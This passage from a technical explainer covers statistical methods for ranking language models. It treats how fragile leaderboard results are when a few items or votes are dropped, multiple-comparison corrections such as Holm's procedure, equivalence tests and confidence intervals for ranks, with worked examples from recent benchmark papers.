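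A different approximation, the one-step Newton method, corrects for this. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as slightly slower but more accurate for observations with high leverage (a strong pull on the fitted result). For a pooled average, it divides the influence score by one minus the item's share of the units. This gives 0.125/0.497, or 0.251, which is exactly the true change. Pooled benchmark scores are easy to recompute directly, though, so neither approximation is necessary for them.

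AMIP also becomes less accurate when many items must be removed to overturn a result, but this matters less. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies AMIP to gene activity in cells, points out that a result is no longer a concern if it survives so many removals.

### Sensitivity without outliers

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on household profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4, with a standard error of 3.19. Removing 15 gave a significant positive effect of 7.03. The original estimate was far from significant, so it had not established the sign of the effect. The result of removing 15 households is more troubling because it changes the conclusion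 from no clear effect to a significant positive one.

It is tempting to blame such results on outliers. Broderick and colleagues show that extreme values are not necessary. The largest change from removing a share α of the data is approximately

change = noise × shape

For a mean difference, the noise is the standard deviation s of the paired differences. The shape depends on α and on the tails of the differences, and it can't exceed √(α(1 − α)). If the differences are normally distributed and α = 1%, the shape is 0.027, so removing the 1% of items that most favour A lowers A's mean lead by 0.027 × s.

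Even when the differences are normally distributed, removing 1% of the items can lower the lead by about 0.027 × s, regardless of the benchmark's size. A barely significant lead equals 1.96 × s/√n, which is smaller than 0.027 × s once the benchmark has more than about 5,400 items. On larger benchmarks, removing 1% of the items can therefore reverse such a lead.

When removing a few items reverses the order of two models, the reason can be either that those items are unusually large or that the lead is small compared with the spread of the differences. The list of each item's contribution shows which explanation applies. On HellaSwag, for example, the gap between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B is a net 46 items and barely significant. Removing 47 of the leader's wins, or 0.5% of the benchmark, reverses the order, even though every item counts equally.

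For the same reason, trimming may not help. In a study of cash payments to poor families in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found that trimming outliers from the outcome data did not necessarily make the results less sensitive. Outliers add noise, but a result can be too noisy even without them.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues used AMIP to test chatbot rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, under which

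P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(rating of B − rating of A))

To test whether removing a few votes could change which model ranked first, Huang and colleagues fitted the ratings and compared the leader with each other model, starting with the closest. For each pair, they estimated how much each vote affected the rating gap, removed the most influential votes and refitted all the ratings. They could remove votes between any two models, since votes involving a third model can also affect the gap. They report only reversals that appeared in the refitted ratings.

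| Platform | Judges | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

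On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

All votes have the same nominal weight, but surprising ones have more influence. If the ratings give a model a 95% chance of beating some opponent, a loss to that opponent lowers its rating about 19 times as much as a win raises it. A few odd votes can therefore drive a result the way a few large items can. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated both of the decisive votes as atypical of what users would prefer. That is a good reason to inspect them but not to delete them, because a search for votes that hurt one model will miss the equally odd votes that helped it.

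The figure of two votes is a worst case that Huang and colleagues deliberately searched for. When they instead removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% removed, it stayed first in 97% of trials. On all the other platforms, randomly removing 1% never changed the leader. Two votes were enough on Chatbot Arena mainly because its top two models were nearly level.

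Confidence intervals reduce the sensitivity but don't remove it. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on bootstrap intervals, in which a model ranks below another only if its whole interval lies below the other's, so several models can share first place. Removing 29 votes (0.05%) still changed which models were in the top group. A bootstrap interval describes variation between random samples, whereas AMIP describes the worst case for one sample.

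Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges for its human votes. This is plausible, but they also find that rankings are more fragile when the ratings are close. MT-bench compares only six models, so a wider gap between the top two could explain much of its greater robustness.

### One task out of eleven

The same problem can arise when the units are whole benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, whose perplexity calculation pools tokens, also compared five language models by their unweighted average accuracy on 11 tasks. The two best models, TGTree and Pause-2, had almost the same average. TGTree was trained on text with extra tokens that mark the grammatical structure of each sentence. Pause-2 had two dummy tokens after every ordinary token, which gave it roughly the same extra computation without the grammatical information.

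To see how much the ranking depended on the choice of tasks, Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples of the 11 tasks and recorded which model came first in each. They then repeated this without BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions:

| Model | Average, 11 tasks | First places | Average without BoolQ | First places without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGTree | 55.88 | 52% | 54.71 | 27% |
| Pause-2 | 55.80 | 42% | 55.04 | 67% |
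| Pause-1 | 55.17 | 6% | 54.14 | 6% |

Removing one task, BoolQ, cut TGTree's share of first places from 52% to 27% and put Pause-2 ahead. The ranking changed because TGTree led by 4.16 percentage points on BoolQ but by only 0.86 points when the differences on all 11 tasks were added together.

BoolQ has the largest effect, but removing OpenBookQA, SocialIQA or CommonsenseQA would also put Pause-2 ahead, because TGTree led by more than 0.86 points on each of them. Each model did better on five tasks, and they tied on the eleventh. The order also depends on weighting the tasks equally. Pooling all the questions would put Pause-2 slightly ahead, because it did better on HellaSwag and MMLU, which have about 10,000 and 14,000 questions.

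TGTree does seem better at BoolQ, where a paired bootstrap over the questions gave p < 0.001 in its favour. But this result is weak support for calling it better in general, so Wang and colleagues describe the two models' overall performance as similar.

### When large items deserve their weight

One objection to these checks is that an item's size may reflect its importance. A $10,000 project is worth fifty times as much to a client as a $200 one, and an average that weights them equally could favour an agent that only completes low-priced projects. If removing the most expensive project changes the ranking, that doesn't show the original ranking was wrong.

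The objection is correct about the weight, but the checks don't require anyone to reduce it; they show which items a claim depends on. In the large-item example, A scored higher in total, and one item accounts for the whole lead. Similarly, Broderick and colleagues don't recommend discarding a result that depends on a few observations, but they would treat it as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population.

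How much this dependence matters therefore varies with how the result will be used. Someone who has exactly those 100 jobs to do should choose A, if A would score about the same on them again. For different jobs, they would need to know how the models compare on large jobs in general, and the benchmark contains only one. Adding more large items solves this problem. With ten large items and 90 small ones, the effective number of items rises from 3.9 to 12, and the evaluator can report results for large and small items separately.

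The case for pooling also depends on what the units measure. Dollars are a reasonable measure of value to a client. The number of automatic checks on a coding problem may only reflect how many the author chose to write, so a problem with 100 checks is not necessarily ten times as important as one with 10. Even where the weights are right, a scoring error on a large item changes the pooled result more, so evaluators should check the scores of the most influential items by hand before publishing a ranking.

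## Claims of significance across many pairs of models

Most evaluations compare more than two models, and every extra model adds several pairs. An analyst who tests each pair at the 5% level will often report some differences due only to chance, even if each test has the right error rate. Rankings add to the problem, because readers pick out the winner or the widest gap after seeing the scores.

### How false positives accumulate

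A set of k models contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 11 models make 55. If none of the 11 differ, the analyst should expect 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 false positives. The last column below gives the chance of at least one, for equally good models whose scores are equally noisy and equally correlated:

| Models | Pairs | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
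| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 11 | 55 | 2.75 | 68% |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 92% |

With 55 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 94%. It is lower here because the tests of A against B and A against C share A's scores, so a model that scores high by chance tends to produce several false positives at once.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the differences an analyst reports, counted as zero when the analyst reports none. If a paper reports 40 significant pairs with a false discovery rate of 5%, about two of them may be false. Controlling the family-wise error rate at 5% is stricter, because it allows only a 5% chance of any false positive. The family-wise error rate suits a few prominent claims, such as which model is best, and the false discovery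 rate suits a first screening of many models.

### Holm's procedure

Sture Holm published the usual method for controlling the family-wise error rate in 1979. For m tests, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, so that the largest stays as it is.
3. If a result is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match. Cap all results at 1.
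4. Report a difference wherever the adjusted p-value is at most 0.05.

To see why this works, suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true one, at least m₀ hypotheses are left, so its p-value is multiplied by at least m₀. A false positive therefore requires some true null hypothesis to have a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less. The chance of that is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

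The older Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by m. For the false discovery rate, the standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure of 1995, which multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by m/i and then lowers any result that exceeds a later one. Here are all three for five invented p-values:

| Raw p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
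| 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| 0.030 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Two differences are significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm never gives fewer significant differences than Bonferroni and has the same guarantee, so there is no reason to use Bonferroni for p-values. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence, which comparisons between pairs of models don't clearly satisfy.

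In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models on engineering problems generated from 150 templates. They ran a sign-flip test on the per-template differences for each of the 55 pairs of models, and 36 pairs differed significantly after Holm's correction. With fewer than 1,099 random sign patterns per test, no pair could have been significant after correction.

### Using the correlation between pairs

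Holm's procedure allows for the worst possible dependence between tests. An analyst with item-level scores can estimate the actual dependence by bootstrapping the largest statistic:

1. For every pair of models, divide the mean difference by its standard error to get t.
2. Subtract each pair's mean difference from its item differences, so that they average zero.
3. Draw items with replacement, using the same items for every pair. Recalculate all the t values and record the largest absolute one.
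4. Repeat this thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold, and every pair whose original t is further from zero counts as different.
5. Remove those pairs and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the rest, until no more pairs pass.

For the 11 equally good models above, the first threshold would be about 3.22 standard errors, compared with 3.32 for the first step of Holm's procedure. That reduces the number of items needed by only about 5%. The reduction is larger when a leaderboard contains several versions of one model that give nearly the same answers, because comparing each version with an outside model is nearly the same test.

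*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies both methods to 395 models on six benchmarks, using a bootstrap that gives items random weights. It uses only 200 draws, so only about ten of the recorded values lie above the threshold, and the true error rate of a nominal 5% threshold varies by about 1.5 percentage points from one set of draws to another. Holm's procedure has to correct for 155,630 one-sided tests among the 395 models, so the first difference it declares significant must be at least about 5 standard errors. That is a gap of about 8 percentage points on a benchmark of 1,319 right-or-wrong questions where exactly one of the two models is right on a third of the questions.

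### Five models and 3,023 dilemmas

Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, combined Holm's procedure with bootstrap confidence intervals and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. They asked AI models for advice on 3,023 personal dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which guests advise listeners. One language model extracted the solutions that the guests and the AI models proposed, and another matched them. A model's score on each dilemma ranges from 0 to 1, and is higher when the model proposes the same solutions as the guests and agrees with them on whether to recommend those solutions.

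The analysis covers five models, with average scores of 0.568 (Mistral Small 3.2), 0.522 (Gemma 3 27B), 0.521 (GPT-5), 0.516 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 0.484 (Odin Large). Kostiuk and colleagues calculated percentile bootstrap intervals with 10,000 resamples and ran a signed-rank test on each pair of neighbours in the ranking, with Holm's correction for four tests. The last column below undoes the correction by dividing the two smallest p-values by 4 and 3 and the next by 2:

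| Pair | Mean gap | 95% interval | Holm-adjusted p | Raw p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, Gemma 3 | 0.046 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁹ | 6 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Gemma 3, GPT-5 | 0.001 | −0.008 to 0.009 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.015 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Odin Large | 0.032 | 0.022 to 0.042 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |

A gap of 0.001 has a raw p-value of about 0.06, while a gap five times as large has a p-value of 0.29. The two confidence intervals are almost equally wide, so a difference in noise doesn't explain this. Based on those intervals, a t-test would give a p-value of about 0.8 for the smaller gap and 0.3 for the larger one.

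This happens because the interval describes the average difference, while the signed-rank test responds to the pseudomedian. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 have almost the same average, but their differences are probably slightly lopsided. If few dilemmas are tied, a p-value of 0.06 means that one model comes out ahead on about 52% of random pairs of dilemmas, though the published table doesn't show which one. With slightly more data, the paper could have reported a "significant" difference between two models whose averages are within 0.001 of each other.

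Kostiuk and colleagues chose the signed-rank test because the scores are bounded and far from normal. With 3,023 dilemmas and such symmetric intervals, a t-test would also have worked, and it would have compared the averages they used to rank the models. Their main finding doesn't depend on the choice of test, since Mistral Small leads by about ten standard errors. The dilemmas come from only 347 episodes, so resampling episodes would be safer. Gemma 3 did the matching and was also one of the models tested, and no significance test can correct for any advantage this gave it.

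### Choosing which pairs to test after seeing the ranking

Kostiuk and colleagues ranked five models by score and tested only the four pairs of neighbours, out of ten possible pairs. Choosing tests after seeing the data usually inflates the rate of false positives, but choosing neighbours doesn't, because ranking places models with the closest scores next to each other. If five models are equally good, uncorrected tests find a significant gap between at least one pair of neighbours in about 0.8% of evaluations, and between the first and last models in 29%.

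However, testing only neighbours can miss clear differences. If five models are each one standard error from the next, no two neighbours differ significantly, yet the first and last are four standard errors apart. Tests of neighbours also don't cover claims about other pairs. Kostiuk and colleagues call the three middle models statistically indistinguishable from one another, but they didn't test Gemma 3 against Gemini 3 Flash. They also left a sixth model, Mistral Large 3, out of the significance analysis, and including it would have changed which models are neighbours.

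An analyst who might have highlighted any pair, depending on the results, should correct for all of them. With five models, that means ten tests instead of four.

### Intervals that overlap

Some papers judge whether two models differ by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose two scores have equal standard errors and their intervals just touch. The p-value for the difference is 0.006 if the scores are independent and 0.00009 if their correlation is 0.5. For a single pair of models, intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals, as in the first section's example, don't rule one out.

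Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *XREPOTEST*, use both the overlap rule and a paired test, which give different results. They asked models to write software tests for functions in five programming languages. For Rust, with the surrounding file in the prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded on 21.2% of functions (interval 18.6% to 23.8%) and GPT-5.2 on 17.9% (15.5% to 20.4%). The intervals overlap, and treating the results as independent would give a p-value of about 0.08, but McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, gives 0.0013.

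The caption of their table describes the p-values as Holm-corrected, but 0.0013 is the uncorrected value for the test statistic they report. Correcting for the three pairs of models in that setting would give at most 0.004. Multiplying by 90, the number of comparisons in the whole study, would give about 0.12. A corrected p-value is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which tests the correction covers.

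Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, noticed overlapping intervals and followed up with a sign-flip test. They compared AI research assistants on 65 questions, with another AI model judging the answers. The table shows the results for the top two systems:

| Judge | Gemini DeepResearch | OpenAI DeepResearch | Gap and interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.692 (0.640 to 0.741) | 0.620 (0.569 to 0.670) | 0.073 (0.027 to 0.117) | 0.003 |
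| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.810 (0.751 to 0.864) | 0.771 (0.723 to 0.818) | 0.039 (−0.025 to 0.097) | 0.219 |

The paired test finds a significant difference between the systems under the first judge, even though their intervals overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the ranking of the top two depends on the judge. These results alone support that only weakly, because Gemini scores higher under both judges, and a significant result under just one of them doesn't show that the judges differ. Showing that would require testing the difference between the two judges' score gaps, which is 0.034 with a standard error of about 0.04 if the gaps are independent. Better support comes from an earlier judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, under which OpenAI scored slightly higher, 0.703 to 0.693.

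### Showing that two models are equal

Under the second judge, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.025 to nearly 0.10, so this result does not show that the two systems are equal.

Showing that two models are nearly equal requires an equivalence test. The analyst chooses a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and then usually runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is at or above the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is at or below minus the margin. If both tests reject at 5%, the analyst concludes that the models are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

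Gull and colleagues reworded 275 of their engineering problems to see whether the wording affected scores. No model's score changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, but they could bound the change within ±0.05 for only nine of the 11 models. For the other two, they could not rule out a larger change.

In the social-norms comparison, the interval for the difference between the averages of Gemma 3 and GPT-5 lies within ±0.01, so an analyst who had chosen a margin of 0.01 beforehand could call the averages equivalent. The interval for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash extends to 0.015, so their averages are equivalent with a margin of 0.02 but not with a margin of 0.01.

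Equivalence takes about as many items as detecting a difference of the same size. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin m requires

n = 8.6 × (s / m)²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For the dilemmas, s is about 0.24, so a margin of 0.01 would need nearly 5,000 of them.

### Results that don't divide the models into tiers

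Readers often want groups of models that are "statistically tied". Pairwise tests may not produce such groups, because A may not differ significantly from B, nor B from C, while A differs significantly from C. For example, if A scores 1.5 standard errors above B, and B scores 1.5 above C, then A scores 3 above C, assuming the standard error is the same for every pair.

This happened in the engineering benchmark, where three of the ten pairs among the five best models differed significantly after Holm's correction. If the five fell into tiers, so that two models differed only when they were in different tiers and always did then, the number of differing pairs could not be 3. It would be 0, 4 or anything from 6 to 10. Gull and colleagues therefore describe the order of all 11 models as graded. An analyst in this position should publish the full table of pairwise results, because any grouping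 would hide some of them.

With the signed-rank test, results can even go in a circle. Suppose three models have these scores on 600 items:

| Items | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Models A, B and C all average 0.2. A beats B by 0.2 on a third of the items and loses by 0.1 on the rest, and the signed-rank test favours A with p = 0.014. It also favours B over C and C over A with the same p-value, and all three results remain significant after Holm's correction, with p = 0.043. More items with the same pattern of scores would make the p-values smaller. Averages can't form a cycle like this, so three such results from a test of the mean difference couldn't all be correct.

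### Trying several tests

An analyst who runs a t-test, a signed-rank test and a sign test on one pair of models and reports the smallest p-value raises the false-positive rate. For normal differences on a large benchmark, the rate rises only from 5% to about 8%, because the three results are strongly correlated. The choice of test matters more on lopsided data, because the tests use different measures of the centre. In the earlier example with 20 large wins and 80 small losses, the analyst could choose a test that gave a significant advantage to whichever model they preferred.

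The same problem arises when analysts choose among judges, prompts or subsets of items after seeing the results. They can avoid it by naming one primary test before they score the models, then reporting the others alongside it. If they didn't name one in advance, they should apply Holm's procedure to all the tests they tried.

### Which model is best

The claim that the top model on a leaderboard is the best one usually draws the most attention. A confidence interval for each model's score doesn't test this claim, because which model ranks first depends on every model's score.

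The winner's score also tends to be too high. With 11 equally good models whose scores each have a standard error of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.5, the highest score exceeds the true value by about 0.022 on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the leaderboard winner's curse and corrects it with a bootstrap that draws fewer items than the benchmark contains. An ordinary bootstrap treats the observed gaps between scores as real. With smaller samples, the noise is larger relative to those gaps, so models with equal true scores change places more often, as they would on new benchmarks. Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining bias shrinks faster than the standard error if the true scores fall into exact tiers with gaps between them. Real models may not fall into such tiers, but Xu and colleagues also checked the method with split samples and simulations.

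*The Leaderboard Lottery* examines how often the winner is truly best. In data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the reported winner was the best model in only 0–58% of cases when the prompts were resampled. As a remedy, the paper adapts a method called multiple comparisons with the best, which gives a set of models that contains the true best at least 95% of the time. One version works as follows:

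1. Take one model and calculate how many standard errors each of the others is ahead of it.
2. Compare the largest of these values with a threshold from the bootstrap of the largest statistic.
3. Keep the model in the set if the value is below the threshold.
4. Repeat for every model.

The true best model drops out of the set only if another model wrongly appears significantly better, and the threshold limits the chance of that to 5%. On six simulated leaderboard tasks, the sets contained 8 to 35 models. In the social-norms comparison, the set would contain only Mistral Small.

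Even when the set is large, choosing the reported winner may do little harm. If 35 models are nearly equal, a winner picked by luck is the best about 3% of the time, but it may be only slightly worse than the best. Any model in the set could plausibly be the best, so a buyer can choose among them on price or speed.

*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) makes a related claim about the efficiency of programs written by 13 models. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model significantly beat on running time, energy use or memory. This is close to a confidence set with one member, but it combines three measures, so another model could match GPT-6 Astra on running time and be excluded because of memory alone. A model is also less likely to be significantly beaten when there is little data, and one of the two problem sets contains only ten problems.

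### Confidence intervals for ranks

Pairwise tests also give a range of plausible ranks for every model. With rank 1 as the best,

best plausible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

worst plausible rank = number of models − number of models significantly worse

For the social-norms comparison, tests of the averages would probably rank Mistral Small 1, the three middle models 2 to 4, and Odin Large 5.

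Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, distinguish two guarantees. If the analyst applies Holm's procedure separately for each model, each interval contains that model's true rank at least 95% of the time. This is enough for a reader interested in one model from the start, but not for one who picks a model because it came first. Applying Holm's procedure once to all the tests gives wider intervals, but all of them contain their models' true ranks simultaneously at least 95% of the time. With 15 models, the analyst corrects for 210 one-sided tests together, rather than 14 at a time for each end of a single model's interval.

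Neuhof and Benjamini then showed how much the intervals depend on what counts as an independent unit. They used the results of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt:

| Unit | Number of units | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | One rank per model |
| Prompt wording | 100 | Similar to single answers |
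| Subject | 57 | Overlapping; for example, three models could be fourth |

The averages are the same in every row. The intervals for subjects are wider mainly because the models' relative strengths vary more between subjects than between wordings. Using only 57 wordings, to match the number of subjects, didn't change the pattern.

The subject intervals suit a claim about new subjects if the 57 subjects are like a random sample from the wider set the claim covers. The single-answer intervals are too narrow for almost any claim beyond these exact results, because they treat 100 wordings of one question as independent evidence. Many readers would want a claim about new questions on the same 57 subjects. For that, the analyst should average over the wordings and resample questions within each subject.

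With 570,000 answers, even a trivial gap can be highly significant. If two models disagree on a third of the answers, a test that treats all answers as independent has 80% power to detect a gap of 0.2 percentage points. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore also test whether one model leads by more than 2 percentage points. With this margin, the rank intervals overlap for all three units. The margin should again come from outside the data, or from a separate part of it.

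A bootstrap interval for a model's rank can be built by reranking the models in each resample and taking the middle 95% of that model's ranks. This method fails when models are tied, because resampling reproduces the observed gaps between them as if they were real differences. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), these intervals covered the true ranks of tied models only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from Holm-corrected tests. When no models were tied, the bootstrap intervals also reached 98%. The paper also combines a model's rank intervals from many tasks into a wider interval that predicts its rank on a new task, provided that the new task comes from the same population.

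### Tests based on mean ranks

An older way of comparing many models is to rank them on each item and average the ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the mean ranks differ at all, and the Nemenyi test then compares pairs of them. The standard error of the gap between two mean ranks is

SE = √( k(k + 1) / (6n) )

for k models and n items without ties. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili objected in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* (2016) that the comparison of two models then depends on which other models are in the study.

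Suppose A beats B on 180 of 300 items and B beats A on the other 120. A third model, C, comes last whenever A wins and lands between the two whenever B wins. A different third model, D, does the reverse. The scores of A and B never change:

| Models ranked | A's mean rank | B's mean rank | Gap in standard errors | Model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.5 | A |
| A, B and C | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | B |
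| A, B and D | 1.4 | 2.2 | 9.8 | A |

All three results are significant, even with the Nemenyi threshold of 2.34 standard errors for three models. Adding C reverses the result for A and B because each of B's wins now puts the two models two ranks apart, while each of A's wins still puts them only one rank apart. A developer could change which of two models looks better by choosing which other models to include.

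Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair with a signed-rank or sign test that uses only those two models' scores. The result then doesn't depend on third models, but it can still conflict with the averages. When the leaderboard reports average scores, a paired test of the mean difference avoids both problems. Holm's procedure or the bootstrap of the largest statistic can account for the number of pairs.
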